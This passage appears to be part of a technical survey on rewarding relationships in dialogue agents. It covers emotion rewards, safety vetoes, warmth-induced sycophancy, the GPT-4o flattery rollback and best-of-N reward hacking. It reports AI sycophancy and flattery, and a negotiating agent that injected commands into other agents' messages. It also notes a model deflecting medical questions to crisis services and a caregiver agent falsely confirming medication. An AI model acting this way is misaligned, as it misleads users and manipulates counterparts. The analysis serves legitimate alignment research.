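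After learning from examples alone, the model gave understanding the most weight throughout a conversation. Once it was also trained on human preferences, it gave the most weight to responding to feelings until around the eighth turn, when understanding overtook it. It also gave feelings more weight when the user's emotions were negative. These results give some support to SocialRL's early emphasis on rapport, although someone looking for comfort may want a different opening from someone negotiating a price.

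The researchers trained agents with several versions of the reward and tested them on SentientBench, a set of supportive conversations with simulated users:

| Reward | Score | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 91.4 | 72.3% |
| Equal weights, changing criteria | 64.2 | 34.3% |
| Changing weights, fixed criteria | 41.6 | 1.3% |
| Rubrics learned from examples only | 28.2 | 10.7% |

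Changing the weights made a large difference here, and changing the criteria made a larger one. However, the researchers compared the changing weights only with equal weights. In SocialRL, well-chosen constant weights did better than equal weights, and they might here too. The low score for rubrics learned from examples alone also suggests that a reward can change from turn to turn and still work poorly.

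The training conversations lasted eight turns, so the agents would rarely have reached the stage where understanding matters more than feelings. CARE's advantage therefore probably came from adjusting to each user's state rather than from following a fixed order of stages. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds compared CARE's replies with those of two earlier methods, and chose CARE's 51.5% of the time and each of the others' about 24% of the time.

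### Emotion by the turn, success by the dialogue

Another option is to keep the weights constant but reward the two goals over different lengths of time. LUSTER, the booking agent of Feng and colleagues, learns from the user's emotion after each turn and from task success over the whole dialogue.

For the emotion reward, the agent writes six candidate replies and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive reaction scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. Training compares each score with the average for the six replies and skips turns where all the reactions are the same. The agent therefore gets credit only for a reply that did better than its alternatives, not for having a cheerful user.

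For the success reward, a dialogue earns 80 if the user gets everything they need and −40 if not, with a cost of 1 for each turn before the last. One network predicts the eventual reward from the current situation, and another predicts it from the situation and the agent's action together. The difference between the two predictions is the success advantage, which estimates how much the action helped. LUSTER then adds the two signals:

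combined reward = 0.1 × success advantage + emotion advantage

The small weight compensates for the much larger numbers in the success reward.

An immediate reaction can't reflect a mistake that the user discovers only later. Training the Llama version on emotion alone raised average sentiment from 0.342 to 0.404, but it also raised the rate of missing or invented details from 1.50% to 2.19%. Feng and colleagues point out that a reply may please the simulated user even when its information is wrong or incomplete. With both rewards, the error rate was 1.71% and sentiment was 0.352, so adding the success reward removed most of the extra errors but also most of the gain in sentiment.

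In a trial with human users, 90.9% of the 99 who rated LUSTER said it had given them everything they needed, compared with 87.8% of the 98 who rated a version without emotion modelling or reinforcement learning. Average sentiment after the conversation was 4.22 out of 5 for LUSTER and 4.05 for the simpler version. These differences are small, and they don't isolate the effect of rewarding emotion because the simpler version also lacked the success reward.

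In the conversation logs, LUSTER asked for clarification more often than the simpler version (72.7% against 53.1%) and ended warmly more often (22.2% against 10.2%), which may be what users liked. But it could still misjudge the stage of a conversation. After one user had received the information and said thanks, the agent asked what day they would like to travel.

### Rewarding a change in the other person's state

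Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, train an agent to play a caregiver who has to persuade a simulated dementia patient to take medication, eat or go to bed. Their method, T²-GRPO, rewards the change in the patient's state. A patient may already be upset when the conversation starts, and a reward for the patient's mood at each turn would then penalise the agent for a problem it didn't cause.

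The patient simulator labels its own behaviour at each turn, with labels such as crying, smiling or pushing the caregiver away. Fixed rules convert these labels into levels of distress and resistance, each from 0 to 3. The turn rewards are

distress reward = previous distress − current distress

resistance reward = previous resistance − current resistance

If distress goes from 2 to 3 and then to 1, the rewards are −1 and 2. Their sum, 1, is the difference between the first level and the last. An agent can't increase this total by upsetting a patient and then comforting them, or by prolonging a pleasant conversation. SocialRL's turn rewards lack this property because every good turn adds to the total.

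A model judge also scores each whole conversation for progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's final state. Within a group of ten conversations, T²-GRPO ranks the results on each score, from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best, and adds the ranks:

advantage = three ranks for the whole conversation + two ranks for the current turn

The two turn ranks cover only the change immediately after a reply. If a necessary but unwelcome remark briefly upsets the patient, any credit for its later benefits has to come from the three conversation scores.

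Song and colleagues use ranks because most turns leave the patient's state unchanged. With GDPO's normalisation, they argue, one improvement penalises all the unchanged conversations. Ranking only partly solves this. If distress falls by one level in one conversation out of ten, GDPO gives that conversation about 2.85 and the others −0.32, while ranking gives 1 and −0.11. Each penalty is one ninth of the credit in both cases, but ranking does stop a rare change in one score from dominating the sum.

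The researchers compared T²-GRPO with other training methods, using a judge from a different model family:

| Method | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.61 | 12.3% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with ranks and turn rewards | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Adding only the turn rewards to GDPO raised the score for the patient's emotional and behavioural course from 0.71 to 0.81. The turn rewards measure nearly the same thing as that score, so a large gain is unsurprising, but overall quality also improved.

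PPO did worse than GRPO here but much better in SocialRL. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues gave PPO all the rewards as a single sum at the end of the conversation, so its value network had no rewards for individual turns to learn from.

### Keeping safety out of the sum

The last row of the table adds a safety veto. Song and colleagues object to treating safety as one more score in the sum, because good results elsewhere could then offset a dangerous act. For example, a caregiver might calm a confused patient by agreeing that the patient has taken their pills when they haven't. The patient becomes less distressed and less resistant, but misses a dose.

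T²-GRPO uses a separate judge to check each conversation for unsafe endorsements, actions and permissions, and for coercion that makes the patient more upset. A conversation that passes keeps its advantage, which lies between −5 and 5, while one that fails gets −16 at every turn, however well the caregiver did otherwise. If safety were a sixth rank in the sum, a violation could lower the total by at most 2, and the other five ranks could easily make up for that.

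Adding only the veto to GDPO cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8%, but caregiving quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72. When the ranks and turn rewards were also used, the veto reduced violations without lowering quality. It assigns credit crudely, though, because a kind and harmless opening gets the same −16 as the dangerous remark that follows it.

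## Does rewarding the relationship help or harm the task?

A caregiver who falsely agrees that a patient has taken their pills wins goodwill by giving up on the task. In SOTOPIA-RL, however, rewarding only the relationship improved the goal score about as much as rewarding the goal itself. The difference may be that being liked helps when the agent needs the other person's consent, but an agent that has to tell the truth will sometimes have to say things the other person doesn't want to hear.

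### When the other person has to agree

The largest test of the first half of this explanation is a negotiation competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. In one scenario they haggled over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In two others, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate. These negotiations covered several issues, and both sides could gain by giving way on the issues that mattered less to them.

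A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, meaning how assertive and competitive they were. After each negotiation, the agents also rated the experience of dealing with the other side. The researchers' regressions imply these differences between an agent with a warmth score of 100 and an equally dominant one with a score of 0:

| Outcome | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
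|---|---|---|
| Chair: value claimed | +4.9 (not significant) | −3.5 (not significant) |
| Chair: other side's rating | +0.5 | +0.02 |
| Several issues: own points | +259 | −61 |
| Several issues: joint value | +547 | +1 (not significant) |
| Several issues: other side's rating | +0.6 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, with dominance at zero, the deal rate was about 57% at warmth 0 and about 73% at warmth 100. But when they reached a deal, warm agents earned about 61 fewer points, from a base of roughly 1,800. The joint value hardly changed, so those points went to the other side. Softer bargaining may not explain all of this loss, because warm agents also closed difficult deals that colder agents would have lost.

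The ratings suggest that goodwill was partly a result of the deal. Warm agents got better ratings overall, but had almost no advantage in negotiations that ended in agreement. There is also little sign that warmth led to better deals by encouraging the other side to disclose its priorities. If it had, the joint value of the deals should have risen.

These are correlations, and warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in any measured outcome. The warmth also came from instructions rather than training with a reward.

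Individual agents did much better or worse than these averages. The agent that claimed the most value planted commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, but its ratings from the other side were among the worst 4%. The overall winner planned carefully before negotiating. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's rating.

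### Two older systems

The idea that rapport helps with a task is older than large language models. *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content* (Yu, Rudnicky and Black, 2017) describes an agent built to promote the film *Captain America: Civil War*. The agent mixed small talk with eight kinds of task message, such as asking whether the user had seen the film. Its reward was a weighted sum of how appropriate each reply was, how long the conversation stayed on one topic, how many different words it contained and how many turns it lasted. The reward did not include task success or how much the user liked the agent.

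Fifty crowdworkers talked to each version. With small talk, 78% of conversations succeeded and users rated their engagement at 4.4 out of 5. Without it, the figures were 23% and 2.3. However, a conversation counted as a success if the user received all the task messages, so success depended largely on keeping people talking. Conversations lasted 15.8 turns with small talk and 5.3 without. Whether users would like to see the film is a better measure of promotion. Of the 90 users whom the agents asked, 80% said they would, but the researchers didn't compare the versions on this measure.

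The improvement may also have had little to do with rapport. The agent without small talk had nothing suitable to say when its task messages didn't fit, and only 31% of its replies were appropriate, compared with 77% for the full system.

Pecune et al. rewarded rapport more directly. Their agent did better when it adapted to each user, so whether rapport helps may depend on the user as well as on the task. Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, since current agents write their own replies and can be friendly while doing the task.

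### When the other person's feelings are the task

In emotional support, the two goals are nearly the same. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to comfort simulated users. After each reply, the program simulating the user updated an emotion score on a scale of 0 to 100, and the final score was the reward. The model's average score in test conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

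The researchers report that the model largely kept its ability in mathematics and programming, but tests of those skills don't measure whether it would still correct a user who was wrong. Training also shifted its style from offering solutions to showing empathy, which would be less useful to a user who needed a solution. The same kind of simulated user supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real users.

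### When the agent has to tell the truth

A chatbot doesn't need the user's approval to answer a question correctly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether making a chatbot warmer affects its accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to preserve every fact while validating the user's feelings and writing like a close friend. The rewriting instructions are in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

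The researchers then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies. The models ranged from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Before and after training, the models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

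| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the gap was 6.8 points without either addition. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, so these are large increases. In one example from the preprint, a user asks whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat. The warm 70-billion-parameter Llama model responds that it is glad the user asked, then that many of these foods can contain hidden meat.

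To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point gap to 7.0.

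The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and did not reward any model for how a user felt, so it offers only indirect evidence about relationship rewards. A reward could do less damage than this training did if it favoured kind corrections over kind falsehoods. It could also do more, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, while the examples in this study were meant to keep the facts intact.

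### Was warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the harm comes from the training data rather than the warmth. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on several versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies. Another used the warm rewriting, and a third adapted the tone to the subject, for example by being warm about personal troubles and direct about mathematics. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

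| Training data | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 56% | 64% | 3.66 |
| Original replies | 69% | 49% | 59% | 3.16 |
| Warm replies | 71% | 50% | 59% | 4.26 |
| Adapted tone | 71% | 48% | 60% | 3.28 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on warm ones. That is hard to reconcile with the cold-style control, but differences between the two studies may explain it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their control only on larger models, which may lose less accuracy when retrained, and used about a tenth as many conversations. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, which leave less room for a friendly tone to affect the answer. Neither study rules out an effect of warmth in free conversation.

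Emotional messages also had mixed effects. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to test questions for six versions of their models. All six became more honest on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs. But five became less accurate at medical reasoning, and the original Llama model sometimes referred people with medical questions to crisis services instead of answering.

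In a small experiment, the same researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an actual empathy reward, using GRPO on 3,000 prompts. A judge scored how well the model understood the user's feelings, how warmly it replied and whether it addressed what the user needed. A smaller part of the reward covered qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but the judge had no correct answers to check against.

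The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score fell from 26% to 20%. Its scores on mathematics and the misconceptions test didn't change, and its medical knowledge score improved slightly.

This is the most direct evidence that rewarding empathy can harm accuracy, but it comes from one model and one training run. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so a six-point difference is about eight answers. The experiment also had no control with a neutral reward, so Shi and colleagues' objection to the earlier warmth study applies here. Training on emotional conversations might have weakened factual recall regardless of the reward.

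### How a feedback signal made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A change to the reward had contributed to the problem.

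OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, covering things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it discusses added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

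Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. Suppose training uses one reward, and the developer adds a second that varies just as much, is uncorrelated with the first and has the same weight. The first reward's correlation with the total falls from 1 to about 0.71. If the second reward is based on thumbs-up ratings and users often give these to flattery, it also pushes the model towards behaviour the first discourages. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, so this only illustrates how the problem could have arisen.

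OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the positive signals from users. The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward.

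Other research suggests that approval is a poor guide to whether advice is good. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which participants preferred sycophantic chatbots even when the advice was bad. Advice from these chatbots about personal conflicts also made people less willing to apologise and more certain that they were right.

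OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be closer to relationship quality, but rewarding it would discourage flattery only if users eventually discovered that the advice was bad and connected this with the chatbot.

### Adding warmth without losing accuracy

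Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. Shi and colleagues tried something similar with supervised fine-tuning. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples covering the abilities they wanted to preserve, such as mathematics, medicine and correcting false claims. One version was warm throughout, while the other was warm only for emotional support, firm for corrections and professional for medical questions.

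Both versions avoided most of the earlier losses in factual accuracy, partly because many of the examples came from the training sets of the benchmarks the researchers used for testing. Tone still affected honesty. The consistently warm version lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 percentage points, while the version with the adapted tone lowered two of the scores by 8 and 6 points and raised the other by 20. With either version, empathy improved slightly in two models and fell in the third.

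Instructions alone can also improve both qualities. When Shi and colleagues told Llama to put correctness first and warmth second, its empathy score rose from 3.47 to 3.78 and its honesty score rose from 50% to 85%. Telling it to put emotional connection first raised empathy much further, to 4.69, but honesty fell slightly from the original 50% to 48%, and accuracy on misconceptions fell from 74% to 68%. Warmth may therefore harm the task only when it is pushed beyond a moderate level.

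Insisting on facts can also make models less supportive than they should be. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in long conversations, some in which the model should resist agreeing with the user and others in which the user deserved support. The models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. Instructing them to be factual reduced sycophancy in every model, but also made the models withhold support when it was warranted. Of the cited sycophancy failures, 94% came after the first reply, so tests with a single question would miss most of them.

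### Does the need for approval explain the results?

A little mathematics makes the explanation more precise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats training as a push from a starting model towards replies with higher rewards, and measures agreement with the user separately from accuracy. The same approach works for task success. If training rewards only the relationship and has a KL penalty, the ideal result is

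new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × e^(λ × relationship score)

where λ is the strength of the push (1/β in the earlier notation). If λ increases slightly, then

change in average task success ≈ change in λ × covariance(task success, relationship score)

Rewarding the relationship helps the task when the covariance is positive, meaning that the more successful replies also tend to be better liked, and harms it when the covariance is negative.

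For example, suppose a user is wrong about something and the agent is equally likely to give any of three replies. A blunt correction scores 2 for the relationship, a kind correction scores 4, and agreeing with the user scores 5. At first, the agent is right 67% of the time. With λ at 1, the probabilities become 4%, 26% and 71%, so the agent is right only 29% of the time. Adding 2 points to the reward for each correction raises the probability of the kind correction to 67%, and the agent is right 76% of the time.

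The covariance depends on both the task and the agent's current replies. A rude negotiator can gain goodwill and reach more agreements by being polite. Once the negotiator is polite and a deal is likely, the main way left to please the other side may be to concede more. This would explain why warm agents in the competition reached more deals but earned fewer points from them. That result doesn't fit the rule that approval helps whenever the task requires consent.

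Several findings do fit the rule. In RLVER, the agent succeeded only if the simulated users felt better, and rewarding it for their feelings worked. The warm models' extra errors increased when users stated a false belief, which is when pleasing the user conflicts most directly with telling the truth. In the GPT-4o episode, users often wanted advice, and their approval didn't prove that the advice was good.

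The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher even when users asked a plain question and gave no sign of which answer they wanted. A wrong answer to a trivia question is unlikely to please anyone, so a conflict between approval and truth can't easily explain those errors. Forgetting might explain them, since Shi and colleagues found losses after training on ordinary replies. It could also contribute to the seesaw effect, in which training on creativity and empathy made a model worse at following instructions.

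The effect can also differ between models on the same task. When Feng and colleagues rewarded their booking agents only for the user's sentiment, success fell with Llama and rose with Phi, even though both needed the user's approval equally. In SocialRL, removing the score for relational attunement lowered goal success by only 1.5 percentage points, although many of the tasks depended on persuading someone.

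Most of the evidence that the relationship helps the task comes from agents that negotiated with or comforted simulated partners, while most of the evidence of harm comes from chatbots that answered questions after supervised fine-tuning. The studies differ in their training methods and tests as well as in whether the agent needed approval, and none varied only the need for approval.

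## What does best-of-N selection show about the trade-off?

Whether rewarding the relationship helps the task depends on whether the agent's better-liked replies also tend to be its more successful ones. Best-of-N selection offers a way to find out without training the agent. Each time it is the agent's turn:

1. The policy writes N candidate replies to the conversation so far.
2. A reward model scores each candidate.
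3. The system sends the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest.

The other person answers, and the procedure repeats with the same policy. If two agents share a policy and a value of N but use different reward models, any difference between their conversations must come from chance or from how the reward models rank replies. Reinforcement learning doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because its results also depend on the algorithm, its settings and random variation between training runs.

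### How far selection moves the agent

Although the policy doesn't change, the replies that reach the other person do. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit on the KL divergence between the selected replies and the policy's ordinary ones:

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1) / N

For N = 16, the limit is about 1.84. The formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is nearly so when the policy rarely writes the same reply twice, but too high when only a few replies are possible. If a policy has two equally likely replies, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula's value grows without bound as N increases.

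The limit rises slowly, reaching only 4.55 when the number of candidates goes from 16 to 256, so selection is a fairly gentle way to change an agent. But the limit applies to a single reply, and the divergences add up over a conversation. Over ten turns with 16 candidates each, the total could reach 18.4.

Beirami and colleagues also show that a selected reply beats a fresh reply from the same policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 94% for N = 16. This is because each of the 17 replies, the 16 candidates and the fresh one, is equally likely to score highest. However, the same reward model is used both to select the reply and to judge which one wins, so a high win rate doesn't show that people would prefer the selected reply.

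### Choosing among four replies

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the teammate who can't help, and two reward models score them on SOTOPIA's scales:

| Reply | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist that the teammate must help | 7 | −3 | 2.0 |
| Offer to do one of the teammate's chores in return | 6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ask for ten minutes instead of an afternoon | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
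| Thank the teammate and do the work alone | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

Best-of-N selection would pick the insistent reply if it used only the goal model's score, and the thanks if it used only the relationship model's score. With a weighted sum that puts 0.5 on each score, it would pick the reply asking for ten minutes. With a threshold rule that takes the highest goal score among replies with a relationship score of at least 0, it would pick the offer to do a chore.

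Small changes to the rules can also change which reply they pick. If the minimum relationship score were 1, the threshold rule would also pick the ten-minute request. If the weight on the goal were 0.8, the sum would pick the insistent reply. A developer can try all of these rules on the same stored candidates, but only for one turn, because the teammate's next message depends on which reply the agent sends.

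### Selection in SOTOPIA

Yu and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test the reward models from SOTOPIA-RL. The policy was the model that had only learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. These are the results on the hard scenarios:

| Reward model used for selection | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Relationship | 6.83 | 2.86 | 4.14 |
| Goal | 6.97 | 2.44 | 4.13 |
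| Knowledge | 7.04 | 2.61 | 4.49 |
| All three combined | 6.85 | 2.48 | 3.86 |

Best-of-N selection shows little sign of a trade-off. Selecting for the relationship raised the relationship score by 0.37 and the goal score by 0.07. Selecting for the goal raised the goal score by 0.21 and lowered the relationship score by only 0.05. This suggests that being liked and making progress are nearly unrelated among the replies this policy tends to write.

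Surprisingly, the combined reward model did worse than the knowledge model on both the goal and the relationship in best-of-N selection, although it had produced by far the best goal score when Yu and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning. Compared with no selection, it hardly improved any score except knowledge.

### Why did the combined model do so poorly?

Chance could explain much of it. Yu and colleagues don't report N or error bars for these results. Their usual test on the hard scenarios has 140 conversations, from 14 scenarios with 10 pairs of characters each. If goal scores have a standard deviation of 2 across conversations, the difference between two agents' averages would have a standard error of about 0.24, which is larger than the 0.19 gap between the knowledge model and the combined model.

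The knowledge scores also suggest that the results are due to chance. If three scores vary equally and any two have a correlation of 0.3, each has a correlation of 0.73 with the average of all three. Selecting on the average should therefore raise knowledge more than selecting on the goal or the relationship alone, but selecting with the combined model raised it less than either. In reinforcement learning, the combined reward did raise knowledge more than the goal or relationship reward, so the reward model itself probably wasn't faulty.

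The candidates may also have been too few or too similar. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 candidates is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.8. When the candidates are close paraphrases, the standard deviation is small, so even the best one is barely better than the rest. This would shrink the differences between reward models, and chance could more easily change their ranking.

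Asking the model for more varied candidates may not help. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) tested small models (up to 4 billion parameters) with verbalized sampling, which asks a model to write several candidates together. In all six configurations, the models used fewer distinct tactics per turn and gave less empathetic replies than with an ordinary prompt.

Choosing one turn at a time is a less convincing explanation. SOTOPIA-RL's reinforcement learning also worked on one turn at a time, so this can't explain why the combined reward did well in training and poorly in selection. Choosing this way may well limit what selection can achieve, though, because a reply that looks best now can lead to trouble later.

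A more promising explanation is that training changed the policy much more than selection could. The imitation model's conversations averaged 14.4 turns. After training with the combined reward, the average rose to 19.6, close to SOTOPIA's limit of 20, and the agent's utterances were about twice as long. Best-of-N selection can only choose among the imitation model's replies, which will rarely be that long.

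Training may also expose weaknesses in a reward model that best-of-N selection does not. Yu and colleagues argue that combining several dimensions makes the reward model more robust and keeps the policy from overfitting to that model's mistakes. This would help more in training, which can push the policy towards unusual replies, than in best-of-N selection, which chooses among ordinary ones.

Another of their reward models fits this account. It scored only the goal, using labels that divided the conversation's score into shares adding up to 1. With best-of-N selection, it produced the highest goal score, 7.20, and a relationship score of 2.58. With reinforcement learning, it produced 6.74 and 1.82, both below the imitation model's scores. A developer choosing a reward model for training by its best-of-N results would have picked this one and ended up with a worse agent.

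### More candidates can mean worse replies

Even selection can expose a reward model's weaknesses if N is large enough. Suppose one reply in 100 makes a generous promise that the agent can't keep, and the relationship model scores these replies above all others. The agent then makes such a promise 4% of the time with 4 candidates, 15% with 16, and 63% with 100. The average relationship score rises with N, but teammates will like the agent less once it breaks its promises.

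Best-of-N selection can cause over-optimisation without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the start of over-optimisation as the value of N beyond which the selected replies get worse. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows this pattern on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. As N increased, the reward model's score kept rising but accuracy peaked and then fell, so the score alone couldn't show where to stop.

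The fall in accuracy was easy to see because mathematics problems have known answers. Relationship quality has no answer key, but a second reward model can provide a partial check. The developer uses only the first model to select replies at several values of N, then scores the selected replies with the second. In the example above, scores from a model that checks whether the agent can keep its promises would fall as N grew.

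If selecting replies for the goal lowers the relationship score, the goal model may be overrating pushy replies. Or pushy replies may really win more help but annoy people, so the trade-off is real. To tell which, the developer needs an independent measure of the goal, such as whether the teammate actually helped. A higher relationship score doesn't prove that the replies are better, since both models may share a bias, for example towards long replies.

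### An experiment with two scores

A robotics experiment distinguishes real trade-offs from scoring mistakes more clearly than any of the dialogue studies. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the system chose the one with the highest total score, with safety and task progress weighted equally.

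The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, such as wrong object positions, then compared the results with those from an accurate simulator. The table shows averages over 60 tasks:

| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

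When the simulator was faulty, selection still helped on average, but it prevented far fewer violations and did serious harm on some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, it succeeded in 50% of attempts with 5 candidates and 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed a strong effect, and each figure comes from ten attempts.

An unsafe movement could score highest in two ways. Sometimes the simulator predicted the violation, but task progress outweighed it in the sum. At other times the simulator missed the violation. A threshold prevents the first kind of choice, so the researchers also tried picking the movement with the most task progress from only those the simulator predicted to be safe.

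The threshold did not prevent missed violations, which became more common as N grew. With noisy object positions, the rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. More candidates gave the system more chances to find a movement that was good for the task but only appeared safe.

The same could happen in a conversation. A minimum relationship score would stop the agent from sending a reply that the relationship model correctly rates as insulting, however much help the reply might get. But with more candidates, the agent is more likely to find a manipulative reply that scores well for the goal and that the relationship model wrongly rates as friendly.

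### Selecting with several rewards

Despite this weakness, a threshold has an advantage over a weighted sum because it doesn't reward further improvement in a score that is already good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) makes this case for language models. It scored replies for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. Once a reply reaches that level, there may be little reason to give up helpfulness for a higher harmlessness score.

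SITAlign maximises one reward while keeping the expected value of others above set minimums. It adjusts the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) instead of choosing among finished replies. When harmlessness had a minimum, GPT-4 judged that SITAlign's replies won or tied on helpfulness more often than those of a method that used a weighted sum, by a margin of 22.3%. When humour had a minimum, the margin was about 10%. Humour is closer to a social quality than harmlessness is, but neither result shows how a person would feel about the agent after a conversation.

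A threshold on finished replies needs a fallback, since every candidate may fail. If 20% of the policy's replies meet the minimum relationship score, all 4 candidates in a set of 4 will fail 41% of the time, and all 16 in a set of 16 will fail about 3% of the time. The counts in the robot experiment excluded such cases, but a dialogue agent still has to reply. It could send the candidate with the highest relationship score, or keep sampling until one passes.

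Beirami and colleagues analyse this last option. If one reply in ten passes, the system needs ten tries on average. The selected replies beat an ordinary reply 95% of the time and have a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30, from the policy's ordinary replies. Best-of-N with 26 candidates wins slightly more often, up to 96% of the time, at about the same divergence, but it needs more than twice as many samples.

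Stopping at the first acceptable reply also limits the damage from replies that are scored too highly. In the false-promcase example, suppose 10% of the policy's output passes the threshold, including all the false promises. The agent would then make a false promise 10% of the time, however many replies it had to sample. The best of 100 candidates would be a false promise 63% of the time.

Another way to limit the damage is to choose partly at random, giving better-scoring candidates a higher probability:

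probability of choosing a reply ∝ e^(β × score)

A very large β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a β of 0 ignores the scores. With a β of 1 and the equally weighted sums from the earlier example, the agent would ask for ten minutes 46% of the time and insist 10% of the time.

Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates. When the simulated robot arm responded too strongly to commands, the best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. With noisy object positions the gains were smaller, and no single β worked best for every kind of error. Changing the weights on safety and progress was less reliable. It helped a great deal in one group of tasks, but with one kind of simulator error it worsened both safety and completion across the tasks reserved for testing.

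Since no fixed setting works everywhere, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection for each prompt. The method uses how extreme the highest scores are to set how strongly it favours them. It did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead discounts scores that may be unreliable. It also warns that discounting too heavily rules out replies that are slightly unusual but better. A tactful compromise could easily be one of these if most of the policy's replies either insist or give up.

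Published tests of these methods on separate task and relationship scores are hard to find. The closest example in dialogue is Sparrow, which chose among eight replies by multiplying each reply's preference score by its rule score.

### Replies that the policy never writes

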